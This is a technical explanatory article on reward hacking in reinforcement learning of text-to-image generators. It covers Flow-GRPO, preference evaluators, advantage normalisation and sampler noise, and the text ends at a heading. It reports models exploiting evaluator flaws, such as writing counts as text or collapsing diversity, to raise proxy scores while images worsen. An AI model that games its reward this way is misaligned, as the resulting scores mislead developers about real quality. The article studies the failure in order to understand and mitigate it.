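# Over-optimisation of image generators and editors against learned reward models in online reinforcement learning

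## What the generator, the evaluator and over-optimisation are

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images, and many now add a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the generator makes pictures, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. This training is "online" because the pictures come from the current version of the generator rather than a fixed dataset. Image editors, which alter an existing picture on request, now often get the same kind of training.

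The evaluator only approximates what people want from a picture. Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, is training that raises the evaluator's score while the pictures get worse, less varied or less faithful to the request. The proxy score is the score from the evaluator used in training. A held-out score comes from an evaluator not used in training. Papers often call it a gold score, though it too only approximates human judgement.

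### From noise to image

Diffusion models and flow-matching models both start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to real images little by little, and a network learns to reverse the process. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, write each step of generation as a draw from a normal distribution:

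$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current noisy image, $c$ the prompt and $t$ the step number. The network predicts the mean $\mu_\theta$ of the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. Generation starts with pure noise $x_T$ and produces the finished image $x_0$ after 50 steps in these experiments.

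Flow matching replaces the predicted mean with a velocity. In the common version that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, build on, a noisy image is a straight-line mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,\qquad v=x_1-x_0$$

The network learns to predict the velocity $v$ from the mixture. For example, if a pixel's clean value is 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4, then halfway along, at $t=0.5$, its value is 0.2 and its velocity is −1.2. Going back from $t=0.5$ to $t=0$ at that velocity adds 0.6 and recovers the clean value of 0.8. A real network cannot do this in one step, because many clean images could have produced the same mixture and the network's prediction averages over them. The sampler therefore takes small steps and computes a new velocity at each one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the openly available model used in most of the experiments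 described below, takes 40 steps by default.

Once the starting noise is set, a flow-matching model follows a deterministic path. Reinforcement learning needs variation between attempts, so Flow-GRPO adds some randomness to each step.

For both kinds of model, researchers treat denoising as a chain of decisions. The generator is the "policy". At each step, its input is the noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and its action is the next image. The evaluator gives one reward at the end, by scoring the finished image. This makes training practical because the exact probability that a diffusion model will produce a given finished image is infeasible to compute, while each step is a Gaussian whose probability is easy to compute. The training algorithm needs only these step probabilities and the evaluator's score, so the evaluator can be a black box.

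An editor works in the same way, except that the network also receives a source image, and the text is an instruction ("make the coat red") instead of a description. The output must carry out the instruction and leave everything else in the source unchanged. These requirements can conflict, and an editor can meet one while failing the other, either by returning the source untouched or by generating a new scene with a red coat. An evaluator for editing therefore has to relate two images and a sentence, instead of the single image and sentence used in generation.

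### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two pictures than to give one picture a consistent mark out of ten. Many evaluators therefore learn from pairs. Annotators see two images made from the same prompt and choose one, and a network learns to output a score $r$ for each image that accounts for their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

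$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose the network gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 69%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. This penalty is 0.37 if the annotator picked A and 1.17 if they picked B. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

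The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would leave the prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, and the pairs do not directly teach the network whether both pictures were poor. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), by Wang, Tian and colleagues, describes how the procedure also reduces varied, context-dependent judgements to one number. An annotator may have preferred A for its composition and C for its accuracy, but the network has to represent both preferences as higher scores.

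PickScore, an evaluator that appears throughout the literature, was trained on many such comparisons. The LAION aesthetic predictor was trained instead on 176,000 individual human ratings. Rule-based evaluators count objects with a detector or read the text in an image, without using preferences.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked four evaluators against human choices in two preference datasets. CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, predicted the human choice 60.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The preference-trained HPS reached 72.9%, and two newer evaluators, ICT and HP, reached 87.6% and 88.5%. ICT and one of the datasets come from earlier work by the same lead author, so the top of that ranking calls for some caution. All four figures measure agreement on images already in a dataset,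 but during reinforcement learning the evaluator also has to score images outside it.

Preference-trained evaluators are accurate only within the distribution of their training data, according to *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The comparisons constrain the score for pictures that resemble the ones annotators saw. If no annotator saw a picture covered in a fine grid pattern, no comparison marked one down, and the network extrapolates a score that may be too low or too high. For pictures drawn at random, these errors would partly cancel. But training moves the generator towards pictures that score well, so between two pictures that a person would find equally good, it reinforces the one that the evaluator overrates. Strong optimisation therefore moves the generator out of the region where the score is reliable and towards pictures that the evaluator overrates.

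Black and colleagues found an early case of over-optimisation. Their evaluator used LLaVA, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), to describe each picture, and rewarded descriptions close to the prompt. When they trained on prompts that asked for a given number of animals, the generator began to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. The evaluator used the lettering as evidence of the count, which presumably does little harm on ordinary photographs.

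### When a proxy is hackable

He and colleagues give over-optimisation a formal condition, which they credit to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward, $R$ the true reward, and $J(\pi,R)$ the average of $R$ over the images that a policy $\pi$ produces. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, a fixed copy of the generator, usually from before reinforcement learning. The proxy is hackable with respect to the reference model if

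$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\tilde R)$$

In words, some generator with the highest possible proxy score is worse, by the true standard, than the generator was before training.

An invented case shows how the condition works. A firm trains a generator on the prompt "a wooden boat with the name ADA on its bow", and the only reward is a text-recognition score. Suppose the generator can make three kinds of picture:

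- a well-drawn boat with the name misspelt (text score 0.6, true value 0.7);
- a well-drawn boat with the name correct in small letters (text score 0.9, true value 1.0);
- enormous letters across a smeared hull (text score 1.0, true value 0.2).

| Generator | Misspelt | Correct | Enormous letters | Average text score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
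| Partway through | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Proxy maximised | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The text score is hackable, since 0.20 is below 0.75, but it was useful for a while, as both averages had risen partway through. The condition depends on where a perfect optimiser would end up. Real training may never reach that point, so a hackable proxy can still yield a better generator if training stops in time. A run can also pass its best point and decline for a long stretch while its images are still better than the reference model's. Practitioners would call that over-optimisation, and it fits the looser definition given at the start.

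Laidlaw and colleagues also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of the starting policy, a condition that He and colleagues omit. Without it, any irrelevant number would count as a hackable proxy, even though nobody would have chosen it. In their traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy optimised for speed produces longer commutes than the human drivers do. In the boat example, the correlation before training is about 0.29. It would have been 1 if the untrained generator had made only the first two kinds of picture. Checking the proxy on that generator's output would then have found no fault, but any training run that later produced the enormous letters would still have had the same outcome.

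Nobody can observe $R$ directly, so researchers cannot test the condition itself. In practice, they look for a proxy score that rises while held-out scores fall or human judgements are unfavourable.

### Quality, diversity and what the evaluator leaves out

Papers tend to use "reward hacking" for several kinds of damage. Wang and colleagues' survey separates visual degradation, loss of variety and trade-offs between capabilities, each of which needs its own measurement.

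Lower image quality is visible in single images. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) lists blur and abnormal composition as the usual signs. Others are oversaturated colour and grid-like texture. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, and accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Without a KL penalty, which penalises moving away from the reference model, DeQA, a quality score not used in training, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 on a separate set of general prompts. With the penalty, accuracy was the same and DeQA was 4.01. Their claim that very little reward hacking occurred therefore depends on the penalty.

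Diversity can collapse while each picture still looks fine on its own. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, DeQA rose slightly, from 4.07 to 4.16, and the LAION aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 6.15. But the outputs converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly the same image for a prompt. The formal condition above also does not detect this damage if $R$ rates one image at a time, because a generator that always returns the same excellent picture has the highest possible average. Diversity collapse can therefore occur even with an accurate evaluator, since maximising an average score favours repetition. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat collapse as a structural tendency of the objective.

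Neglect is harder to notice because it affects what the evaluator does not score. He et al. trained the same base model to render text, again without a KL penalty. After 600 steps, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but the model's GenEval score had dropped from 0.63 to 0.52 because it had become worse at counting and placing objects, which the text evaluator did not score. When they trained on GenEval without the penalty, text accuracy stayed roughly the same, at 0.60, but the model got worse in other ways. Ba et al. found a milder version of neglect when they trained on CLIP alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, while the two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, were down 2.8% and 4.4%.

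One run can show all of these problems together, which helps to explain why papers merge the categories. In He and colleagues' text-rendering run, the GenEval score dropped, the preference score HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and their diversity measure fell from 21.84 to 18.15. A safeguard that improves one of these scores may not improve the others.

### History: 2023 to May 2025

Two concurrent projects in 2023 brought policy-gradient training, which uses only the evaluator's scores, to text-to-image diffusion models. DDPO, by Black and colleagues, trained on up to 398 prompts at once, while DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, studied KL regularisation and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. Black and colleagues had no general remedy for over-optimisation, so they picked by hand the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated. The same year, Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL and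 Clark and colleagues introduced DRaFT, both reward-gradient methods, which differentiate through the evaluator. In January 2024 *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reported that both methods often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, and that a DRaFT model trained for aesthetic score had collapsed to very similar pictures. The next month Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made over-optimisation their main subject in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They trained on one evaluator, plotted other evaluators' scores against its scores, and found that raising DDPO's update frequency from 2 to 100 per epoch sped up learning and worsened over-optimisation. They considered policy-gradient methods less susceptible than reward-gradient ones but less sample-efficient, although *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy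 Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) still calls both families highly prone to over-optimisation. All of this work used diffusion models. In May 2025 Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO extended online reinforcement learning to flow-matching models, using GRPO, an algorithm from language-model training that scores each image against others made from the same prompt.

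## How Flow-GRPO turns scores into changes in the generator

In each round of Flow-GRPO, the current generator makes a group of images for each prompt, and the algorithm compares the scores within each group. It then makes the denoising steps that produced the higher-scoring images more probable and those that produced the lower-scoring ones less probable. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24 images at 512-pixel resolution, and trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole network.

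GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) descends from an older algorithm, PPO. PPO usually trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward, and measures each attempt against that prediction. GRPO instead measures each attempt against the average reward of its group. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes it as a critic-free variant that works by relative ranking. Dropping the critic saves memory, but comparing attempts only within their group discards the absolute score, so a group of 24 poor pictures can produce as strong an update as a group of 24 good ones.

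### Making the sampler random

The deterministic flow-matching sampler causes two problems for reinforcement learning. The starting noise is the only source of variation between images, and it gives too little for efficient training. The algorithm also needs the probability of each denoising step, which for this sampler requires a compute-heavy calculation of how the velocity field stretches or compresses the space around the image.

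Liu and colleagues therefore replace the sampler's ordinary differential equation (ODE), $dx_t=v\,dt$, with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise along the way. Extra noise alone would spoil the picture, so the equation also needs a correction. They derive it from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how drift and noise together move a probability distribution, by requiring that the distribution of noisy images stay the same at every $t$:

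$$dx_t=\Big[v-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

Here, $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy images at time $t$, $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of the added noise, and $dw$ is a small random increment. Time runs from 1 down to 0 during generation, so $dt$ is negative and the correction moves the image towards more probable regions.

The gradient $\nabla\log p_t$ looks like something a new network would have to learn, but the velocity already contains it. Given a clean image $x_0$, the noisy image is Gaussian with mean $(1-t)x_0$ and standard deviation $t$, and the gradient of its log density works out as $-x_1/t$, where $x_1$ is the noise. The network's velocity implies an estimate of that noise, $\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)v$. Putting $-\hat x_1/t$ into the equation and taking a step of length $\Delta t$ gives the sampler used in training:

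$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\Big[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\hat x_1\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,z,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $a$ is a constant that the developer chooses. Each step removes a little more of the predicted noise than the ODE would, then adds new noise.

The pixel from the earlier flow-matching example had the value 0.2 at $t=0.5$, a velocity of −1.2 and an underlying noise value of −0.4. With $\Delta t=0.1$, the ODE moves it to 0.32. With $a=0.7$, $\sigma_t$ is also 0.7 here. The correction raises the destination to about 0.34, and the fresh noise adds a random offset with a standard deviation of 0.22. The step is now a draw from a known Gaussian, as in a diffusion model, so the algorithm can compute its probability.

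The formula for $\sigma_t$ adds most of the randomness early in generation, when the image is still mostly noise. At $a=0.7$, $\sigma_t$ is 2.1 at $t=0.9$ and 0.23 at $t=0.1$. Liu and colleagues chose $a=0.7$ by experiment on the text-rendering task. At $a=0.1$ the generator explored too little and the reward rose slowly, while raising $a$ from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Higher values degraded the images until the reward was zero and training failed.

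Flow-GRPO also cut the number of denoising steps in training to 10 and kept Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's usual 40 for inference. Training ran more than four times faster and reached the same final reward. Using 5 steps did not reliably save more time and sometimes slowed learning.

### From scores to advantages

Once the evaluator has scored a group of $G$ images, the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage. Write $\tilde R_i$ for the reward of image $i$, with the tilde marking it as a proxy, as before. Then

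$$A_i=\frac{\tilde R_i-\text{mean}(\tilde R_1,\dots,\tilde R_G)}{\text{std}(\tilde R_1,\dots,\tilde R_G)}$$

Suppose four images receive rewards of 22.01, 22.02, 22.03 and 22.04. Their mean is 22.025 and their standard deviation is about 0.011, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images with rewards of 18, 20, 22 and 24 have a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, but they get the same advantages because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in spread between the two groups.

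If these rewards came from an evaluator trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, it would predict a 50.7% chance that a person prefers the best image to the worst in the first group, and a 99.8% chance in the second. Both groups affect the update equally strongly, even though the first group's ranking is barely better than chance.

In *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give an example of a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.0008. They call the result an "illusory advantage", which amplifies trivial differences and encourages reward hacking. They also show that the spread of rewards within a group shrinks during training. Groups with very little spread therefore become more common late in a run, when the generator has already made most of the improvements that the evaluator can measure.

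Normalisation gives small but consistent scoring errors a large effect. Suppose a generator already draws the wooden boat correctly, with the right name on the bow, in all 24 images. The remaining differences in score come from something else, perhaps slightly sharper planking. If the evaluator gives sharper planking an extra hundredth of a point every time, the sharper images score highest in every group, and normalisation scales that hundredth of a point up to a full-strength update towards sharper planking.

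Developers normalise scores in different ways. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* used the mean and variance of a whole training batch, partly because its 1.5 million prompts made separate statistics for each prompt impractical. If the two example groups formed one batch, the first group's advantages would all lie between 0.29 and 0.32, so the differences between them would hardly matter. But all four images would count as good merely because their prompt happens to score well. Other developers keep the groups and replace the scores with pairwise comparisons.

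### Ratios, clipping and the update

The advantages enter an objective that the training algorithm maximises:

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ is the set of weights in training, and $\pi_\theta$ is the generator that uses them;
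- $\mathbb E$ is an average over prompts and over groups of images that the generator made before the update;
- $G$ is the number of images in a group and $T$ the number of denoising steps, and the inner sum runs over those steps;
- $A_i$ is the advantage of image $i$;
- $\rho_t^i$ is the importance ratio of image $i$ at step $t$ (papers usually write $r$);
- clip replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit, and $\varepsilon$ sets the width of that range;
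- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The importance ratio is the probability of a sampled step under the updated generator, divided by its probability under the generator that sampled it:

$$\rho_t^i=\frac{p_\theta(x^i_{t-\Delta t}\mid x^i_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x^i_{t-\Delta t}\mid x^i_t,c)}$$

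Sampling images is expensive, so developers usually split each batch into smaller parts and make several updates from it. After the first update, the generator is no longer the one that made the images, and the ratio corrects for the difference. As Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flow-DPPO*, the Gaussian steps give it a simple form:

$$\log\rho_t^i=\frac{\|x^i_{t-\Delta t}-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2-\|x^i_{t-\Delta t}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s_t^2}$$

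Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_\theta$ are the means that the old and updated networks predict for the step, and $s_t=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ is the standard deviation of the noise added in that step. The ratio exceeds 1 when the updated mean is closer than the old mean to the step the sampler took.

In the earlier pixel example, the old mean was 0.34 and the standard deviation was 0.22. If the random draw puts the pixel at 0.50 and the image earns a positive advantage, the objective rewards the network for making 0.50 more probable, so the update raises the mean. If the new mean is 0.36, the ratio is about 1.06. A negative advantage would lower the mean instead. The network's predictions therefore shift towards the random displacements that occurred in high-scoring images and away from those in low-scoring ones.

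Clipping limits how far one batch can push the generator. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a ratio of 1.06 on an image with a positive advantage is past the limit, so raising it further doesn't improve the objective and that denoising step stops contributing to the update. If the image has a negative advantage, the same ratio means the generator has moved in the wrong direction, and the minimum in the formula keeps the full penalty until the ratio comes back down. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* uses a much narrower range, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.0001. Ping and colleagues show that the ratios tend to fall below 1, which makes the limits lopsided.

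Clipping restrains the generator only relative to its state at the start of each round, so the generator can still drift far from the original model over hundreds of rounds. The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that measures distance from that model.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether simpler updates would do as well. With the same group size, they tried fine-tuning on the best image of each group, weighting images by their rewards, and training on the best and worst images as a preference pair. Flow-GRPO scored higher than all of these on both PickScore and GenEval. The methods were optimising these same scores, so the comparison shows that Flow-GRPO is an effective optimiser, but not how good the images are at a given score.

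### One final score for every step

The advantage in the objective has no subscript $t$, so all ten steps get the same credit or blame for the finished image's score. But early steps determine the layout and late steps the fine detail. A badly composed image can still score highest in its group because of its texture, and the update then reinforces the bad composition too.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, tried to measure how often the final reward gives a step the wrong credit. They used a preference model designed to rate intermediate steps and compared its ratings with the final rewards on 400 prompts. Of the steps this model rated better, 37% belonged to the image with the worse final reward, and of those it rated worse, 44% belonged to the image with the better one. They describe this as approximately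 half of all steps, though the figures are nearer two-fifths. An unknown part of this disagreement comes from the preference model's own errors, since even a model that guessed at random would disagree with the final reward half the time.

Misplaced credit mostly adds noise to training. If a step's random displacement had no effect on the score, it appears in winning images as often as in losing ones, and its influence cancels over enough groups. With 24 images per prompt the cancellation is incomplete, so each update also slightly changes features unrelated to the reward. This is one possible cause of the neglect described earlier, in which a generator gets worse at things the evaluator does not score.

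*Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that reward hacking in diffusion models is "fundamentally rooted" in applying one reward signal across all stages of denoising. This seems too strong, because better credit assignment makes the algorithm optimise the proxy more accurately, including where the proxy is wrong. If a text-recognition evaluator gives its highest score to enormous letters across a ship's smeared hull, perfect credit assignment would help the generator find those letters sooner.

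The proposed fixes have drawbacks. Shao and colleagues estimate a reward for each step by jumping from the half-finished image to a finished one in a single ODE step and scoring the result. A one-step prediction averages over many possible pictures, so the evaluator scores a crude projection that is probably unlike the images it was trained on. Luo and colleagues avoid intermediate scores. They group consecutive steps into chunks according to how fast the image is changing and compute one importance ratio per chunk, which smooths out the fluctuations. They trained FLUX.1 Dev, another openly available flow-matching model, with CLIP as the evaluator and tested it on GenEval, where the untrained model scored 0.66, Flow-GRPO 0.67 and the chunked version 0.69. The gain is small, but it was measured on a benchmark that did not supply the reward.

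### Grainy images in training

The evaluator scores images from the 10-step random sampler, while users receive images from the 40-step deterministic one. Liu and colleagues found that images from the random and deterministic samplers looked the same at 40 steps, but at 10 steps the random sampler's images had drifting colours and blurred detail.

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, trace part of the problem to the SDE step. The conversion keeps the distribution of noisy images unchanged only if the steps are infinitely small. With steps of ordinary length, the sampler adds more noise than it removes. A noisy image at $t-\Delta t$ should contain noise of standard deviation $t-\Delta t$. The sampler leaves some of the old predicted noise and adds new, independent noise, so the two combine as the square root of the sum of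 their squares:

$$\sqrt{\Big(t-\Delta t-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2+\sigma_t^2\Delta t}$$

This is larger than $t-\Delta t$ whenever $\sigma_t$ is above zero. The noise should vanish at the last step, but on an evenly spaced ten-step schedule with $a=0.7$, the formula leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with 1 for the initial noise. With 40 steps it leaves about 0.02, which fits the clean appearance of Liu and colleagues' 40-step samples. The excess noise also does harm at earlier steps, because the network receives a noisier image than the step number implies and may predict the wrong velocity.

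Wang and Yu's replacement, Flow-CPS, fixes the total in advance:

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=(1-(t-\Delta t))\,\hat x_0+(t-\Delta t)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\hat x_1+(t-\Delta t)\sin\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)z$$

In this formula, $\hat x_0=x_t-tv$ is the predicted clean image and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the share of fresh noise. Since the squares of the cosine and sine add up to 1, the total noise is always $t-\Delta t$, however much of it is new. At the last step both noise terms are multiplied by zero, so the image comes out clean. The importance ratio would then divide by a variance of zero at that step, so Wang and Yu drop the division altogether. Their method failed to converge with the division left in.

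| Model and evaluator | Before training | With the SDE sampler | With Flow-CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, PickScore | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval (with KL penalty) | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The FLUX.1-schnell row is the most informative about leftover noise, because Wang and Yu used four steps in both training and evaluation, whereas the step counts differ in the other rows. The cleaner sampler still finished 0.39 higher. The samplers may have tied on GenEval because an object detector is less affected by grain than a preference model is, although both were also close to the maximum score.

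Liu and colleagues are less concerned about poor training samples. They argue that GRPO needs only the relative order of the images in a group, and that this order stays the same when all the images are equally degraded. Ten-step training gave the same final reward as 40-step training, which partly supports their argument. But Wang and Yu's PickScore results suggest that degradation changes the order somewhat when the reward is based on appearance. The generator might also learn to compensate for grain in the training images that will be absent in normal use.

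Flow-CPS's effect on over-optimisation is less clear. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists it among the methods that reduce reward hacking, and *MixGRPO* (2025) adopts it because cleaner images give more reliable feedback. But the table reports only the scores that the generators trained on, and most of the runs had no KL penalty. A generator that reaches a higher PickScore may have exploited PickScore more thoroughly. Wang and Yu say that a higher reward does not necessarily mean a better image, that their optimised images often contain excessive detail, and that vulnerability to reward hacking remains unsolved. Their sampler removes the grain, which is one cause of wrong scores, but does not correct the evaluator's other errors.

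### Other ways to make the update

DanceGRPO uses the same objective and SDE as Flow-GRPO. It keeps the noise level constant, at 0.3 by default, so it adds relatively more noise late in generation. On the evenly spaced ten-step schedule, the last step would leave noise of about 0.11. DanceGRPO also starts every image in a group from the same noise. When the starting noises differ, some images score higher because of their starting noise, but the update still credits their denoising steps. With a shared start, all the differences within a group come from the noise added during generation, which the importance ratios can credit. However, sharing the starting noise reduces variety within each group.

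MixGRPO and TempFlow-GRPO change the training procedure without changing which outputs the evaluator scores highly. MixGRPO saves computation by using random SDE steps for part of the trajectory and deterministic ODE steps for the rest. Only the random steps have importance ratios, so it trains on fewer steps. TempFlow-GRPO keeps the random sampler but gives the denoising steps different weights in the update to address the credit problem.

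DiffusionNFT departs further from Flow-GRPO. It dispenses with step probabilities and trains on the forward process, in which noise is added to a finished image. The generator makes an image $x_0$, the evaluator scores it, and the algorithm mixes the image with random noise $x_1$ exactly as in ordinary flow-matching training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, write the quantity to be minimised as the average of

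$$q\,\|v^+-(x_1-x_0)\|^2+(1-q)\,\|v^--(x_1-x_0)\|^2$$

where $q$ is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The two velocities are mixtures of the old network's prediction and the new one's:

$$v^+=(1-k)v_{\text{old}}+k\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+k)v_{\text{old}}-k\,v_\theta$$

with $k$ setting the strength of the mixture. At the start of an update, when the two networks agree, the pull on the new velocity is proportional to $2q-1$. An image with a reward of 1 pulls the network towards reproducing it, an image with a reward of 0 pushes the network away, and an image with a reward of 0.5 has no effect. Because the loss needs only the finished image, the training images can come from an ordinary deterministic sampler, without the grain that the SDE leaves. How the developer converts raw scores to the 0-to-1 scale still decides whether tiny differences become large ones.

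DiffusionNFT learns faster than Flow-GRPO, but Xu and colleagues derive both methods from the same objective and attribute the difference to variance. Flow-GRPO's update depends on the random noise drawn at each step, whereas DiffusionNFT's forward-process update replaces that noise with a steadier estimate of the same quantity. Reducing the variance in this way closed the efficiency gap in experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image. On this account, DiffusionNFT optimises the same proxy reward more efficiently, so its speed is no reason to expect it to resist over-optimisation better.

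### Whether policy gradients are harder to exploit

Reward-gradient methods such as ReFL and DRaFT need a differentiable evaluator. They can also use a lot of memory, according to the review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024). The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that they avoid the high variance of reinforcement learning but risk over-optimisation. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* suggests that direct access to the evaluator's gradient may make methods more prone to reward hacking. Its evidence comes from training Stable Diffusion 2 with several methods on ImageReward, an evaluator trained on human preferences, and asking people to compare the results on 400 prompts.

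| Method | Uses the evaluator's gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT (diverged) | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL has by far the highest proxy score but a poor human rank, the pattern expected from over-optimisation. However, its score also rose much further than the policy-gradient run's, and that run might have deteriorated too if it had reached ReFL's 1.290. DRaFT is a fairer comparison because its ImageReward score is almost the same as the policy-gradient run's. People still preferred the policy-gradient images, and DRaFT's aesthetic score had fallen below the untrained model's.

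This supports the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the cause. To prevent over-optimisation, the policy-gradient run also kept training on real images, chosen from a large collection for their high aesthetic scores. That could explain some or all of its lead. RAFT fine-tunes on the highest-scoring images without using the evaluator's gradient, yet it came last.

One possible mechanism involves sharp regions of the evaluator, where a small change to an image produces a large change in its score. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) links these regions to reward hacking in reward-gradient training. Following the evaluator's gradient leads to such changes, much as following a classifier's gradient can produce adversarial images that fool it. The method takes its gradients from a version of the evaluator flattened by perturbing both the images and the weights, which improved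 results on three generators. Most of that evidence consists of automatic scores, with a limited human study.

Policy-gradient methods still use the evaluator's slope, but they estimate it from samples. Xu and colleagues show that, for small updates, the policy gradient equals, on average, an expression containing the gradient of the expected advantage with respect to the noisy image. The expected advantage averages the evaluator's scores over all the finished images that the sampler might reach from the noisy one, which smooths away very narrow peaks but leaves broad errors. Policy gradients may therefore give some protection against faint patterns that only direct use of the evaluator's gradient would find, but little against flaws that random variation can reach, such as oversized lettering, saturated colour or extra texture.

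Results from policy-gradient training fit this reading. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the protective effect as a hypothesis and reports that generators trained with reinforcement learning consistently exploited a wide range of rewards, reaching high scores with unrealistic images full of artefacts. Training Flow-GRPO on GenEval without a KL penalty lowered image quality, although the algorithm never used the gradient of the object detector that supplied the reward. Policy-gradient methods can use any evaluator, which also exposes them to errors unrelated to gradients. Black and colleagues' generator, for example, learned from scores alone to write the number of animals into the picture.

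## Choosing an evaluator for text-to-image training, and how each kind is exploited

Flow-GRPO and similar methods need only a score for each finished image, so developers can use many kinds of evaluator. Most use a preference model, a vision-language model (VLM), or a set of rules applied to the output of an object detector or text reader. Each kind ignores different features of an image, so training against each one damages images in different ways.

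### Preference models built on CLIP and BLIP

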